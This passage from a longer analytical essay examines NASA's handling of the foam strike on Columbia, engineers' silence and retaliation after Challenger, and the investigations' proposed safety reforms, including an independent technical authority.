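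Sources disagree about how much of this was Ham's doing. Transcripts show that the requests never came up in Mission Management Team meetings, and unnamed sources told Spaceflight Now that lower-level managers had mostly blocked them before they reached her. That may be true of Rocha's request, but it doesn't fit Hale's, because the board reported a month later that Ham herself had ended the military's work.

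NASA had other chances to get pictures. On 22 January Mike Card, a manager in the headquarters safety office, discussed the idea with Erminger and with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety. O'Connor said he would defer to the shuttle's managers. The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue a request on Rocha's behalf, but he declined because he thought the managers would refuse again. Conte and a colleague raised the idea with LeRoy Cain, a flight director. Cain checked with Engelauf and then wrote that he considered it "a dead issue".

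The last chance came on 29 January, when Card told William Readdy, the head of space flight at headquarters, about an offer of military help. The Mission Management Team had already decided that the strike was not a safety-of-flight issue, so Readdy accepted the offer only at low priority, and the military took no pictures.

### The "mandatory need"

A manager at United Space Alliance had told Madera that NASA would seek pictures only if they were a "mandatory need". The team discussed this on the afternoon of 22 January and concluded that the pictures were important but that they could not cite a mandatory requirement for them. Most of the team's members shrugged when the board later asked them what "mandatory need" meant.

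The test was nearly impossible to pass. The strongest argument for pictures would have been evidence that the damage might be fatal, but the engineers needed pictures to find that evidence. Uncertainty about the damage made pictures harder to justify, even though it made them more useful. The board compared this to asking engineers to prove that a flight was unsafe, as Marshall's managers had in effect asked of Thiokol's engineers in 1986. It suggested that managers should instead have asked for proof that Columbia was unharmed.

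The engineers may not have needed even that. It should have been enough that pictures might change what NASA did and would cause little disruption. Ham was concerned that turning the orbiter so a camera could see the wing would interrupt the crew's experiments. But checking whether the crew could get home was well worth that interruption.

The engineers also wrongly assumed that Ham had turned down their request. She had been responding to the calls by Hale and Austin, and there is no sign that she had considered Rocha's e-mail. The engineers wanted pictures most of all, and many still thought the request was valid. On 23 January they discussed adding a slide about them to their main briefing for managers, but they dropped the slide and went into the briefing without asking for pictures.

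Schomburg asked the Boeing analysts why they wanted pictures. They replied that an object as big as a large cooler had struck Columbia at about 500 miles per hour. When he pressed them for more, they said that with pictures, everyone would at least know what had happened if something went terribly wrong. The analysts then asked why they were working so hard if managers thought the damage was minor. Schomburg told them they were new and would learn from the exercise.

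Managers knew that foam could be dangerous. Soon after the cancellation, Ham asked Austin and Roe whether they could say that foam was too light to do damage that threatened the flight. Austin's reply that afternoon began with "NO", and he listed the carbon panels among the most critical areas. Schomburg expected only a shallow gouge across two or three tiles, but he told Roe that a large enough piece could cause a fatal burn-through at perhaps 200 to 400 of the 23,000 tile locations on the underside. Neither answer led managers to reconsider getting the pictures.

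### The briefing on 24 January

At 7 a.m. on Friday 24 January, engineers from Boeing and United Space Alliance presented the team's findings to Don McCormack, the chief manager of the Mission Evaluation Room. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. The briefing took 40 minutes and covered five scenarios for where the debris had hit and how big it was. The presenters stressed that they did not know the point of impact and that they had used Crater on debris hundreds of times larger than its test pieces. They also said that their limited analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue.

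An hour later McCormack summarised this for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the charts. Engelauf had already told the meeting that the crew knew about the strike and that there were "no concerns". Mission Control had e-mailed the commander and pilot about it the night before, mainly in case a reporter asked. McCormack said one case was still unfinished and there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the debris's size, where it hit and at what angle. He did not mention the problem with Crater. He said the tiles might have significant damage but the analysis did not predict a burn-through.

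Ham asked whether this meant only replacing some tiles, and McCormack agreed. He added that the debris could have hit the carbon panels, but that they saw no issue if it had. When he said again that the tile damage could be significant, she asked what he meant, and he said an entire tile might be missing. She asked whether it would still be only a "turnaround issue", meaning a repair between flights, and he said yes. Schomburg also gave a reassurance, which Ham repeated for people on the phone who could not hear him. She asked for questions, but there were none. The official minutes, which Ham signed, did not mention the strike.

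In the Columbia board's report, Edward Tufte, who had also criticised Thiokol's charts, critiques one slide from the 7 a.m. briefing. According to Tufte, its title, "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", referred to the choice of models, though it sounds like good news about the tiles. The most important fact was at the very bottom, where the slide gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches and the test piece's as 3. Tufte suggested that the title should have described the models as irrelevant. The slide also used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings that ranged from a barely relevant effect in a test to damage that could kill everyone aboard.

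The slide explains only part of what went wrong. Tufte was right that it buried its main point, and the board thought a senior manager could easily have read it without realising that it described a threat to the crew's lives. But the engineers told McCormack about the size of the foam in person, and he did not show the slides at the later meeting. A clearer slide would also have had to report the team's conclusion that it had found no safety-of-flight issue. McCormack's summary lost more information than the slide did, and any manager could have recovered some of it by asking how to reduce the uncertainty he had mentioned.

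Over the weekend the team finished its last case, which assumed a gouge about 7 inches wide and 30 inches long near the landing gear door and predicted damage to the door but no burn-through. Rocha had been worried about the overall analysis but felt better after speaking to two Boeing engineers, and on 26 January he wrote that there was no safety-of-flight issue. The next day a manager asked Rocha and several other engineers at Johnson whether they agreed, and they all did, though most structural engineers there still wanted pictures.

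A few engineers at Johnson and at NASA's Langley centre kept worrying that the landing gear might be damaged, but their concerns never reached the Mission Management Team. At its last meeting before the landing, the team discussed the strike only when arranging for film of the tank to reach analysts quickly afterwards. Columbia broke up on the morning of 1 February.

### Could NASA have saved the crew?

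On 21 January Ham played down the foam's importance for the current flight, telling the Mission Management Team that "there is not much we can do about it". Notes from the next day record that she gave the same reason for not pursuing pictures, and that the programme did not want to spend the resources. Managers also said that earlier pictures of shuttles in orbit had not been very clear and that any damage would be hard to see. But nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's equipment could do. The board found no evidence that anyone at NASA or its contractors tried to find out how good the pictures would be or what they would cost.

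Ham's view that nothing could be done about severe tile damage had some support. Schomburg shared it, and on 23 January the Debris Assessment Team noted that no other re-entry path would greatly reduce the heating near the strike. But managers had not commissioned any study of a repair or rescue, so they did not know whether she was right.

After the accident, the board asked NASA to work out what might have been possible if managers had known about the damage early. NASA assumed that managers would ask for pictures by 18 January, find them inconclusive and send astronauts outside on 20 January, and that the astronauts would find the hole. The crew would then rest more and use as little air and water as possible. The canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin would run out first, but they could last until the morning of 15 February.

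Astronauts would have improvised a repair by climbing out to the wing and packing a hole, assumed to be 6 inches across, with titanium and other metal from the cabin. A bag of water, frozen by the cold of space, would have held the metal in place. If the patch protected the wing for long enough, the crew could have parachuted out before landing. NASA rated the plan "high risk" because it could not confirm that the patch would survive re-entry.

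A rescue had a much better chance. NASA was already preparing another orbiter, Atlantis, for a launch on 1 March. With ground crews working around the clock, Atlantis could have been ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. That would have left five days before the canisters ran out, and weather records show a launch would have been possible. Four astronauts would have flown Atlantis alongside Columbia, and Columbia's crew would have crossed over in spacesuits. All 11 people would have returned in Atlantis.

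The board called a rescue by Atlantis "challenging but feasible". It would have required NASA to prepare and launch the shuttle without any serious problem, and to risk four more lives on a vehicle with the same foam ramp. It is far from certain that managers would have agreed, or that the rescue would have worked.

Timing mattered as much as the decision to cancel the request. The board wrote that managers would have needed to be sure of the damage before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January. Page had asked for pictures early enough for that, but Hale did not call the military until the seventh day. Even if Ham had let Hale's request go ahead, NASA would have been behind the schedule in its own study. The five days between Atlantis being ready and the canisters running out might have covered a short delay, but the crew would also have started saving supplies later. The study also assumed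 that the pictures would be inconclusive, so they might have helped only by persuading managers to order a spacewalk.

Pictures might not have saved the crew, but they would have made it possible to consider a rescue. Managers gave up that chance because of a belief they had not checked.

### A request for information instead of a recommendation

In 1986 Thiokol's engineers advised against launching and their managers reversed the advice. In 2003, by contrast, the Debris Assessment Team never recommended treating Columbia as damaged, and it officially concluded that it had found no safety-of-flight issue. The Mission Management Team was following its engineers' formal advice when it accepted that conclusion. Spaceflight Now found no obviously questionable decisions by Ham in the transcripts, although it was surprised by how little the managers had discussed the strike.

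This is a fair defence of what managers did with the report on 24 January, but a poor defence of how they had treated the team before then. The engineers reached their conclusion without the pictures they had said they needed. They meant that their analysis had not shown a danger, but managers understood them to mean that there was none. If NASA had given the engineers pictures, or even asked how confident they were in Crater, their formal advice might have been different.

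Columbia's managers also could not keep the crew safe simply by waiting. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers could have waited for warmer weather with the crew safe on the ground. Columbia's crew had to come home eventually, which made it more important to learn about the damage while there was still time to plan a repair or a rescue.

The Debris Assessment Team needed the authority to order the pictures itself, or direct access to someone who could. A veto like the one Hardy's promise gave Thiokol would not have helped, because the team had no launch to stop and, without pictures, no firm case for changing the landing.

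## Why did the engineers stop objecting, and what did objecting cost?

Most of the engineers who stopped objecting believed they had done their part and that the decision belonged to someone else. On Columbia, some also feared ridicule. They may have feared for their jobs too, but there is little direct evidence of that from before either accident. Thiokol pushed two of its engineers aside, but only after they had testified about Challenger.

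### The question nobody answered

After Thiokol reversed its advice, Stanley Reinartz of Marshall asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody replied. In his account for the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly says the reversal had upset him so much that he could not remember hearing the question, and that he left the room as soon as the call ended.

Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson had already given up during the caucus. Thompson stopped when he saw an unfriendly look in Jerry Mason's eyes, and Boisjoly got cold stares and felt helpless. Yet the managers may still have been undecided, since by Boisjoly's account Mason asked them in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly.

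Boisjoly also thought managers were entitled to overrule him. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. He had seen managers do this at other companies. He had had his say, and he saw no point in doing more.

Most of the ten or so engineers in the room said little or nothing. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly recalls that Brian Russell and Bob Ebeling spoke only a few sentences and the others none. He accuses the silent ones of lacking conviction or courage. Their silence did let Mason claim later that some of them had supported him. But he had polled only the managers, so an engineer who wanted to object would have had to interrupt his bosses as they made a decision they had just said was theirs.

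McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, objected more than anyone after the reversal, but few people heard him. He argued with Mulloy while the lines were muted and again after the call ended, so the engineers in Utah could not back him up. His refusal to sign the recommendation also went largely unnoticed. He told the Rogers Commission in May that Mulloy had never asked him to sign, and that he had told Mulloy he wouldn't and that the paper would have to come from Utah. Joe Kilminster, who did sign, said he had not known about the refusal.

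Mulloy disputed that McDonald had kept protesting. McDonald's early testimony gave this some support, since he had told the Commission, "We did change our mind afterwards," but by "we" he may have meant the company. Mulloy's position is hard to reconcile with his own February testimony that, after the call, McDonald told him that if the cold was not reason enough to stop, there was also the ice and the weather where the ships would recover the boosters. McDonald clearly did object, though Mulloy may have heard a list of extra worries instead of a continued protest about the seals.

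McDonald told a House committee in June 1986 that going directly to senior NASA officials would have broken an unwritten protocol. He had also expected Reinartz to tell them. Thirty years later, some radio listeners said the engineers should have called the launch director or even the White House. "You just don't do that," McDonald replied, according to WGBH's *Your Letters Helped Challenger Shuttle Engineer Shed 30 Years Of Guilt* (2016). He said the launch director did not take outside calls, which is a good answer for the engineers in Utah but a weaker one for McDonald, who was at a console at Kennedy on the morning of the launch.

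### The e-mail Rocha did not send

On 22 January 2003 Rodney Rocha learned that shuttle managers would not ask for pictures of Columbia's wing. He wrote an e-mail, which Spaceflight Now reproduces from the Columbia board's report, calling this the wrong answer, "bordering on irresponsible". He warned that severe damage in the worst places could create grave hazards. He admitted that the engineers might not reach a confident answer without more pictures, and guaranteed that they would not if nobody even asked for help getting them. He asked whether they could talk to Frank Benz, the head of engineering at Johnson, before Friday's management meeting, and mentioned NASA's safety posters, which read, "If it's not safe, say so."

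Rocha printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told the board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. He said he had already raised the issue with Paul Shack, a manager in Benz's directorate, and would defer to management's judgement.

He still phoned Shack to ask whether Benz knew about the request, and the next day he told Calvin Schomburg, the tile expert managers trusted, that the wing might burn through on re-entry. Managers in his directorate therefore knew about the technical worry, but not that he, their chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, thought the refusal was close to irresponsible.

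The slogan on the posters also fit Rocha's problem poorly, because he could say only that nobody knew whether Columbia was safe. Managers had made it clear that this was not enough to get pictures.

On 23 January, NASA's liaison to US Strategic Command thanked the military for responding so quickly to the cancelled request, then asked it to confirm any future request through official channels. Unconfirmed requests, the liaison wrote, could "spin the community up" about problems that NASA had not yet vetted. The liaison called the irregular request the one problem that the episode had revealed. There is no sign that Rocha saw this message, but it shows how NASA treated an irregular request for safety information.

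### Landing simulations after hours

Some engineers kept working on the danger without telling the managers in charge of the flight. On 27 January Carlisle Campbell, the engineer responsible for the shuttle's landing gear at Johnson, contacted Bob Daugherty, a landing gear specialist at NASA's Langley centre in Virginia. They worried that Columbia might have to land with two flat tyres if heat got into the wheel well. They did not consider that it might break up before it reached the runway.

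NASA's Ames centre in California had a simulator that could test such a landing. Campbell and Daugherty at first ruled out using it because the Mission Management Team had not formally asked for the work. Astronauts were also using the simulator for training, so the two engineers arranged to run their tests after hours.

The simulated landings with two flat tyres were survivable, but the malfunction was very serious. Daugherty sent his favourable results to a wide group at Johnson, including Rocha and others on the Debris Assessment Team. He shared the most unfavourable ones only with his own managers and a few engineers at Johnson. On 31 January, the day before Columbia was due to land, Campbell wrote to engineering managers at Johnson that the crew could control a landing on two flat tyres. He noted that people had previously thought bailing out was the only option.

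The board was disappointed that the good results had been shared more widely than the bad ones, and that neither Daugherty nor his managers had told the Mission Management Team about their concerns. Sending everyone the worst results would probably not have saved the crew, because the fatal hole was in the wing's front edge and it was already very late. But the way the simulations were handled shows that engineers could be worried enough to work at night and still wait to be asked for bad news.

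### Groupthink, ambiguity and rank

A popular explanation for the Challenger decision is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a close-knit group wanting agreement so much that it stops examining its choices properly. *Group Decision Fiascoes Continue* (Moorhead, Ference and Neck, 1991) applied the idea to the launch and added time pressure and the leader's style as factors that make groupthink more likely. The explanation partly fits, since Boisjoly and Thompson met cold stares, Mason made his preference plain, and Reinartz later described the result as unanimous.

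Groupthink fits the four managers in the caucus better than it fits everyone else. The 34 people on the teleconference were not a close-knit group, and they had argued openly for about two hours. Boisjoly still thought the launch was dangerous when he left the room, so he had not talked himself out of his doubts to keep the peace. Vaughan's explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* fits him better. She argues that people were conforming more to the organisation's rules about evidence and rank than to pressure from a small group. Under those rules, an engineer without numbers had a weak case and was supposed to accept his superiors' decision.

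Research on Columbia puts more weight on uncertainty. *Facing Ambiguous Threats* (2006), by the management scholars Michael Roberto, Richard Bohmer and Amy Edmondson, argues that organisations tend to play down signs that may or may not mean harm, when they should use the time before a possible disaster to investigate. Edmondson is also known for her work on psychological safety, the shared belief that people can speak up without being embarrassed or punished.

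These ideas help explain why it was so easy for the engineers to stay silent. Someone who speaks up annoys a superior or looks foolish immediately, while the benefit comes later and only if the danger turns out to be real. The less certain the danger, the less worthwhile speaking up seems to the individual, even if the possible loss to everyone else is enormous. Members of the Debris Assessment Team told the Columbia board that they feared ridicule from peers and managers if they raised contrary views. Rocha said in a 2003 interview with ABC News that he had felt too low in the organisation to challenge Linda Ham, the chair of the Mission Management Team.

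After the accident, shuttle managers said that engineers with a safety concern were obliged to report it. The board answered that managers had a corresponding and perhaps greater duty to create ways for engineers to be heard. I think the board was right. Rocha had reported his concern in writing and got back a one-line message that nobody was asking for pictures. A manager asking him what he still needed to know would have helped more than telling him to be braver.

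### Should an engineer's "no" bind a manager?

Mason told Bob Lund to take off his engineering hat. Engineering ethics courses still discuss whether Lund, as vice president for engineering, was supposed to give an engineer's answer or to treat engineering as one consideration among several.

The philosopher Michael Davis argues in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991) that Lund should have kept deciding as an engineer. Engineers' professional codes require them to put public safety first, and Davis sees such a code as an agreement among engineers that helps each of them resist pressure. If only one engineer refuses to approve something dangerous, the employer can find another who will, but if engineers generally refuse, each has less to lose by saying no. On this view, Lund let down other engineers as well as the crew when he agreed to decide as a manager.

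Ed Garrison, who ran Thiokol's aerospace group, defended the decision to the House committee by saying that the four men who made it were all engineers by background and could follow the analysis. Kilminster said he had understood the remark about hats to mean that the engineers disagreed, so someone had to collect their views and make an engineering decision, which was Lund's job.

Neither reply is convincing. An engineering degree doesn't help much if the person who holds it has just agreed not to think like an engineer. Kilminster's reading is also odd, because Mason told Lund to do the opposite of making an engineering decision. No engineer had argued for launching, so there were few conflicting views to collect.

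Boisjoly's position is a more serious challenge to Davis. He fought the decision harder than anyone else in the room and still believed that managers had the right to make it. There are good reasons for that belief. Engineers often disagree, so someone has to weigh the danger against the drawbacks of waiting, and engineers have no special expertise in how much risk is worth taking.

But a manager can have the final say on whether to accept a risk without also getting to decide how large it is. Thiokol's managers mixed these up when they said that the seals would probably hold, a technical claim that their own seal experts rejected. If they had instead accepted the experts' view of the danger and launched anyway, they would at least have had to defend that choice openly.

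A rule that managers must always follow engineers' judgement would also have failed on Columbia, where the engineers formally reported no safety-of-flight issue. It seems better to let an engineer's "no" stop a launch until someone resolves the technical objection, because a mistaken "no" usually causes only delay, and to leave managers free to keep questioning a "yes". This rule would have kept Challenger on the ground that morning, but it would not have stopped the earlier flights with damaged seals, which Boisjoly accepted, or got Rocha the pictures he wanted.

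### What testifying cost

Thiokol changed McDonald's job after he testified on 14 February 1986. He told the Commission that the company took away his staff and put him on scheduling, for a time under a man who had once worked for him. A new general manager later made him director of special projects. Thiokol kept him away from Marshall, where he had been helping to investigate the accident, and he believed people were deliberately withholding some of the data from him.

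Boisjoly became the coordinator for the seal redesign, but he came to believe the title was a cover. He writes that Garrison had secretly ordered that he be isolated from NASA, and that other people presented his technical work there, sometimes after changing it. Relations had been bad since the first hearing, when company lawyers advised the witnesses to answer only yes or no. Boisjoly, McDonald and Thompson ignored the advice, and Boisjoly later gave the Commission a packet of his memos. On 1 May, the night before another hearing, Garrison criticised him for airing the company's "dirty laundry", though he also told the engineers to keep telling the truth.

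At the hearing, Rogers asked McDonald whether Thiokol had in effect punished him for being right. "I feel I was," McDonald said. Rogers called this shocking and told Kilminster that the company should be promoting such people. Kilminster pointed out that his own job had also changed, as part of a wider reorganisation. But Thompson, who had also testified candidly, kept his job. Ebeling lost control of the seal task force, but his new boss told him he had too much work, which seemed reasonable to Ebeling at the time.

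The *Los Angeles Times* article *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished* reports that more than 30 Democratic senators signed a letter of protest within days, and that NASA's inspector general opened an investigation. Garrison told two senators that the company had not meant to punish anyone and that NASA had nothing to do with the transfers. The senators still had reservations, partly because Thiokol's chairman, Charles Locke, had just told the *Wall Street Journal* that things would be different once the Commission finished, and that people were paid to work and not to "wander around the country gossiping".

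Locke apologised for those remarks before the House committee in June. He explained that McDonald had spoken harshly about NASA, that the company had to avoid friction with the agency during the redesign, and that Thiokol had similar concerns about Boisjoly. He was denying that the company had punished them, but his explanation confirms that both men lost their access to NASA because of how they had spoken, or might speak, about a customer. An employee deciding whether to be candid has little reason to care whether the company calls that punishment.

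Locke also promised that Thiokol would let any engineer who disagreed with its final recommendation on the new joint present that view directly to NASA and an outside review committee. Nobody had offered Boisjoly or Thompson anything like this on the night before the launch.

### The engineers afterwards

By June, Thiokol had put McDonald back on the redesign, and Locke told the committee that a task force under McDonald would lead it. Boisjoly disagreed. He wrote that McDonald had only got his old job back, and that the managers who had refused to face the faults in the first joint were directing the new one. McDonald's title at the hearing was director of the motor's "verification task force", which shows that he had a senior role but not who made the main design choices. The shuttle flew again with redesigned boosters in September 1988.

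Outside pressure helped Boisjoly less. Some colleagues thought the testimony was hurting the company, and he says Locke made it sound at a meeting in May as if he and McDonald were on probation. He stopped working in July 1986, about a month after the House hearing, and went on sick leave and then long-term disability pay at 60 percent of his salary. According to his CV, also published by the Online Ethics Center, the industry blackballed him and he built a new career on his own. He gave more than 550 lectures, mostly on ethics and professional conduct, and in 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for scientific freedom and responsibility.

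These accounts of retaliation come mainly from the men who suffered it, and Boisjoly was bitter. But Locke's testimony supports their main claim that Thiokol deliberately limited their contact with NASA. Thiokol moved McDonald and isolated Boisjoly after they had spoken to investigators, so the retaliation is weak evidence that the engineers had kept quiet on 27 January out of fear for their careers. It is much stronger evidence that their colleagues could have learned afterward that speaking out might harm their own careers.

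Rocha stayed at NASA after the Columbia accident. Lund, who had changed his vote, also faced consequences when Thiokol reassigned him. In 2016 Lund declined a recorded interview because he did not want to relive the decision.

Ebeling blamed himself for the next 30 years. According to Michigan Public (2026), he beat his hands on a car's dashboard on the morning of the launch and said that everyone was going to die. In WGBH's *30 Years After Explosion, Challenger Engineer Still Blames Himself* (2016), he said God should not have picked him for the job, and called himself a loser. Axios' *Unheard whistles* (2026) reports that he named himself, McDonald, Boisjoly, Thompson and Russell the "Five Lepers". After the 2016 interview, McDonald reminded Ebeling that he had started the argument with his phone call on the afternoon before the launch, and said that without it they would never have had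 a chance to stop the flight.

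## What did the investigations blame, and what did they prescribe?

Thiokol's engineers had warned that launching Challenger was dangerous, and Columbia's engineers had asked for pictures. Investigators of both accidents asked why nothing else at NASA had stopped the managers once the engineers gave up. In 1986 the Rogers Commission concluded mainly that the officials who could have stopped the launch had not heard the facts. That did not explain Columbia, because by the second day of the flight managers had early estimates of the debris's size, speed and origin that turned out to be remarkably accurate, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*. The Columbia board concluded that good information was not enough when the people who received it also controlled the schedule, the budget and the safety rules.

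### The "silent safety" system

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called the flawed decision to launch a contributing cause of the accident. It found that NASA had no system requiring every level of management to consider launch constraints or the waivers that lifted them. The Commission also thought that a working safety organisation might have prevented the accident long before the night of the teleconference. Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, had described five failures of communication or organisation behind the launch decision, and the Commission traced four of them to what it called the "silent safety program".

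One of the four was poor trend analysis. Reliability and quality staff were supposed to notice changes such as the rise in field joint damage, but nobody did. Wiley Bunn, who directed those staff at Marshall, told the Commission that they had the data and that the trend would have been obvious if they had put it together.

The safety system was also too slow for the number of flights. NASA launched Challenger before evaluating further O-ring erosion and a serious wheel brake failure from the previous mission. Challenger's crew did not know about the new brake failure, though they planned to land at Kennedy, where a similar problem had halted landings in April 1985. NASA had let its safety staff shrink after it declared the shuttle operational, apparently because it expected routine flights to need less checking. The Commission thought this was backwards, because more flights meant more anomalies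 and less time to understand each one before the next launch.

The Commission therefore recommended a safety office under an associate administrator who would report directly to the head of NASA. The office would have "direct authority" for safety throughout the agency and be independent of the programmes it checked.

The Rogers Commission also recommended giving the shuttle programme more power. Project managers such as Mulloy had felt more accountable to their own centres than to the programme, so the Commission wanted to put all shuttle funding and work at the centres under the programme manager. A stronger programme manager could have heard about problems like the O-rings, and a stronger safety office could have checked what the manager did about them. But NASA strengthened the programme more than it strengthened the safety office.

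### The safety office from 1986 to 2003

NASA created the office in July 1986 and appointed George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta, to run it. NASA planned to increase its safety and quality workforce by about 24 percent in 1987 and 35 percent in 1988. It moved reliability and quality staff at Marshall and Kennedy out of the engineering organisations and began setting up a way for employees to report hazards outside the normal management channels.

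The early reviews were good. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, followed up the Commission's work. Its *Space Shuttle Accident* (1987) concluded that NASA had addressed, or was addressing, the intent of all 39 recommendations. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, the outside body Congress had created after the 1967 Apollo fire, thought the new office had "come a long way" towards independently certifying NASA's work, and added that future success would depend on support from management.

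But the office never got the direct authority that the Commission wanted. Each centre's safety director reported to the head of that centre, not to Rodney. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that by 2003 the office handled policy, advice, coordination and budgets, but was not responsible for carrying out the safety work. Meanwhile, the shuttle programme had become more powerful. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* describes a single manager in charge of the programme's requirements and scheduling.

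The source of the safety offices' funding was another weakness. GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990) found that the safety offices at NASA's centres had about $124 million for the year, more than 90 percent of it from the projects they oversaw or from the headquarters offices that supervised those projects. Marshall's safety office got $12.3 million of its $13.4 million this way. The new headquarters safety office provided the other $1.1 million, but only for specific tasks. Johnson's safety director had warned headquarters in 1989 that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity." Officials at Johnson said the space station project had given them far too little for safety work and then refused to give more.

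GAO recommended that the headquarters safety office control the money, but NASA refused. It argued that project managers might take less responsibility for safety if another office paid for it, that competing for funds forced safety offices to set priorities, and that central funding would require many more staff. GAO replied that projects should keep paying their contractors to make safe products, which took up most of NASA's $500 million for safety and quality, and that only the much smaller budget for checking that work needed to move to headquarters. This answers NASA's first argument well, because a manager can be responsible for safety without deciding how closely other people inspect the work.

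GAO found no case in which the funding arrangement had made the safety programme less effective, only a risk that it could. The Columbia board made this review sound harsher than it was. It quoted GAO as concluding that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization", but in that sentence GAO was describing the Rogers Commission's 1986 finding. GAO itself concluded that the centres' safety offices were "not entirely independent".

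Some of the reforms seem to have worked for a while. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996) credits NASA with an open culture that encouraged people to discuss safety concerns and take them to higher managers. That year, however, NASA began handing shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance, which took over much of the detailed oversight of safety and quality. NASA relied more on reviews and statistics, and cut mandatory inspections by more than half.

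In 1999, after several close calls, NASA asked a Shuttle Independent Assessment Team to examine the programme. According to the Columbia board, the team warned that managers were using past success to justify more risk, and that the desire to cut costs was eroding risk management. It also said the safety organisation was not independent enough and should return to its earlier role as an independent overseer. This suggests that the safety organisation had made real progress after Challenger and then lost it. NASA formed another team to respond, and that team recommended more open communication, but the agency still did not centralise the funding.

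By 2003 a programme's budget determined how much safety work it could "buy" from a centre. The Columbia board objected that safety experts' livelihoods therefore depended on the programmes they oversaw. Responsibilities also overlapped. One official at Johnson ran the centre's shuttle safety division, managed safety for the shuttle programme, and represented headquarters at critical points in the safety process. Before each launch he led a safety review for headquarters, so he was partly assessing his own work.

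Funding and reporting lines are only part of the explanation for Columbia. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike but were passive, and the board did not show that they kept quiet because of who paid them. Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, worked at headquarters, outside the shuttle programme, yet he also deferred to the shuttle's managers about the pictures. The board gave another, more convincing reason: the safety staff could not do detailed analysis of their own, so at a meeting they could either approve the programme's work or argue against people who almost always had more information.

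### Why the Columbia board blamed culture and structure

The board thought many accident investigations stop too early. They find the part that broke and the person most closely connected with it, then recommend fixing the part and replacing or retraining the person. The board wanted to avoid this, and wrote that NASA's culture and structure had "as much to do with this accident" as the foam. Its executive summary, reprinted in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004), gives the organisational causes the same weight as the physical one.

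Some of these causes were decades old, such as the compromises NASA had made to win approval for the shuttle and the tight budgets that followed. Others were managers' habits, such as relying on past success instead of testing why parts did not meet their requirements, and making decisions through an informal chain of command outside NASA's rules. The Rogers Commission had also traced the history of the booster problem, from a faulty design to a flight risk that NASA eventually accepted. But it still treated the launch decision as one that better-informed officials would have got right.

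The strongest evidence for the board's view is that managers were again asking engineers to prove that a flight was unsafe, even though NASA had redesigned the booster joint and reorganised its management after Challenger. This happened 17 years later and concerned a different part.

The board concluded that NASA had several chances to fix the foam or find out about the damage, and that each time its habits and its division of power made managers less likely to act. That claim is easier to support than the broader one that culture mattered exactly as much as foam. Nobody can measure the two against each other, and the board itself found that the programme was "extremely aggressive" about reducing most threats to safety. A culture that the whole programme shared cannot fully explain why managers took some dangers seriously but not foam.

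The board also drew on two theories that disagree about whether organisations can prevent such accidents. According to high reliability theory, good design and management can make up for human error, even when the technology is very dangerous. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), holds that complicated systems will eventually fail in ways nobody expected, and that extra safeguards can make this more likely because they add complexity.

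The board used high reliability theory to describe the culture NASA needed, in which staff believe they can prevent serious accidents and leaders respond to unanimous agreement by arguing the other side. It also took a warning from normal accident theory that more layers of protection are not always better.

High reliability theory fits Columbia better than Perrow's theory does. Foam had come off the tank on more than 80 percent of the flights with clear enough photographs to check, so its loss was hardly surprising. Perrow's theory is more useful for understanding how the danger crossed organisational boundaries. The foam came from a tank that Marshall managed and hit a wing that Johnson managed, and no office had continuous responsibility for the problem.

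The board chose to change who controlled the shuttle's technical rules. It had considered grounding the shuttle but decided against it, and it thought that improving NASA's policies and procedures alone had critical limitations.

### What the new authority would do

The board's central proposal, recommendation R7.5-1, was an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's costs or launch dates. The table compares its functions with the problems the board had found.

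| Function of the authority | The problem in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Develop and maintain technical standards | NASA had clear requirements, but the programme could waive them more easily than the Navy could waive its own |
| Be the only body that can grant waivers | Of 4,222 items rated Criticality 1 or 1R, 3,233 had waivers, and NASA had not reviewed more than 36 percent of those in ten years |
| Analyse trends and risks | The data sat in several databases that were hard to combine, and NASA had not properly tracked foam losses |
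| Own the failure analyses and hazard reports | Many reports relied on words such as "believed" or on the experience of earlier flights |
| Analyse hazards across the whole vehicle | Since 2001 the programme had required Boeing to analyse only the separate subsystems |
| Decide what counts as an anomaly | The programme had declined to declare one after foam came off STS-112 |
| Independently verify that a shuttle is ready to launch | The programme controlled both the engineering and the safety work behind the readiness review |
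| Approve the plan for recertifying the ageing shuttles | A ten-year review after Challenger had not been rigorous enough |

The power to decide what counts as an anomaly could have changed what happened before Columbia's last flight. Declaring an anomaly after STS-112 would have forced NASA to deal with the foam before the next launch, which the programme was trying to keep on schedule. NASA's main problem database also included only the foam strikes that managers had declared anomalies, so anyone who looked there for a trend would have seen too few strikes.

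Control of waivers would have mattered more for Challenger. Mulloy, who managed the booster project, repeatedly waived the launch constraint on its seals. Under the board's plan, he would have needed permission from someone with no stake in the launch date to fly with a part that did not meet its requirements.

Taking the decision away from the project would not have been enough by itself. An official at headquarters approved the 1983 waiver for the booster joint, but he worked in the office that ran the shuttle programme, so he was not independent in the board's sense.

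An independent body could also have made the same errors. Thiokol's and Marshall's engineers had accepted O-ring erosion that stayed within past experience, and Columbia's engineers formally reported no safety-of-flight issue. The board's proposal would have removed the pressure to launch on time, which was one reason for accepting too much risk. But the authority would also have needed staff and money for tests to better understand how O-rings behave in the cold or how much damage foam could do.

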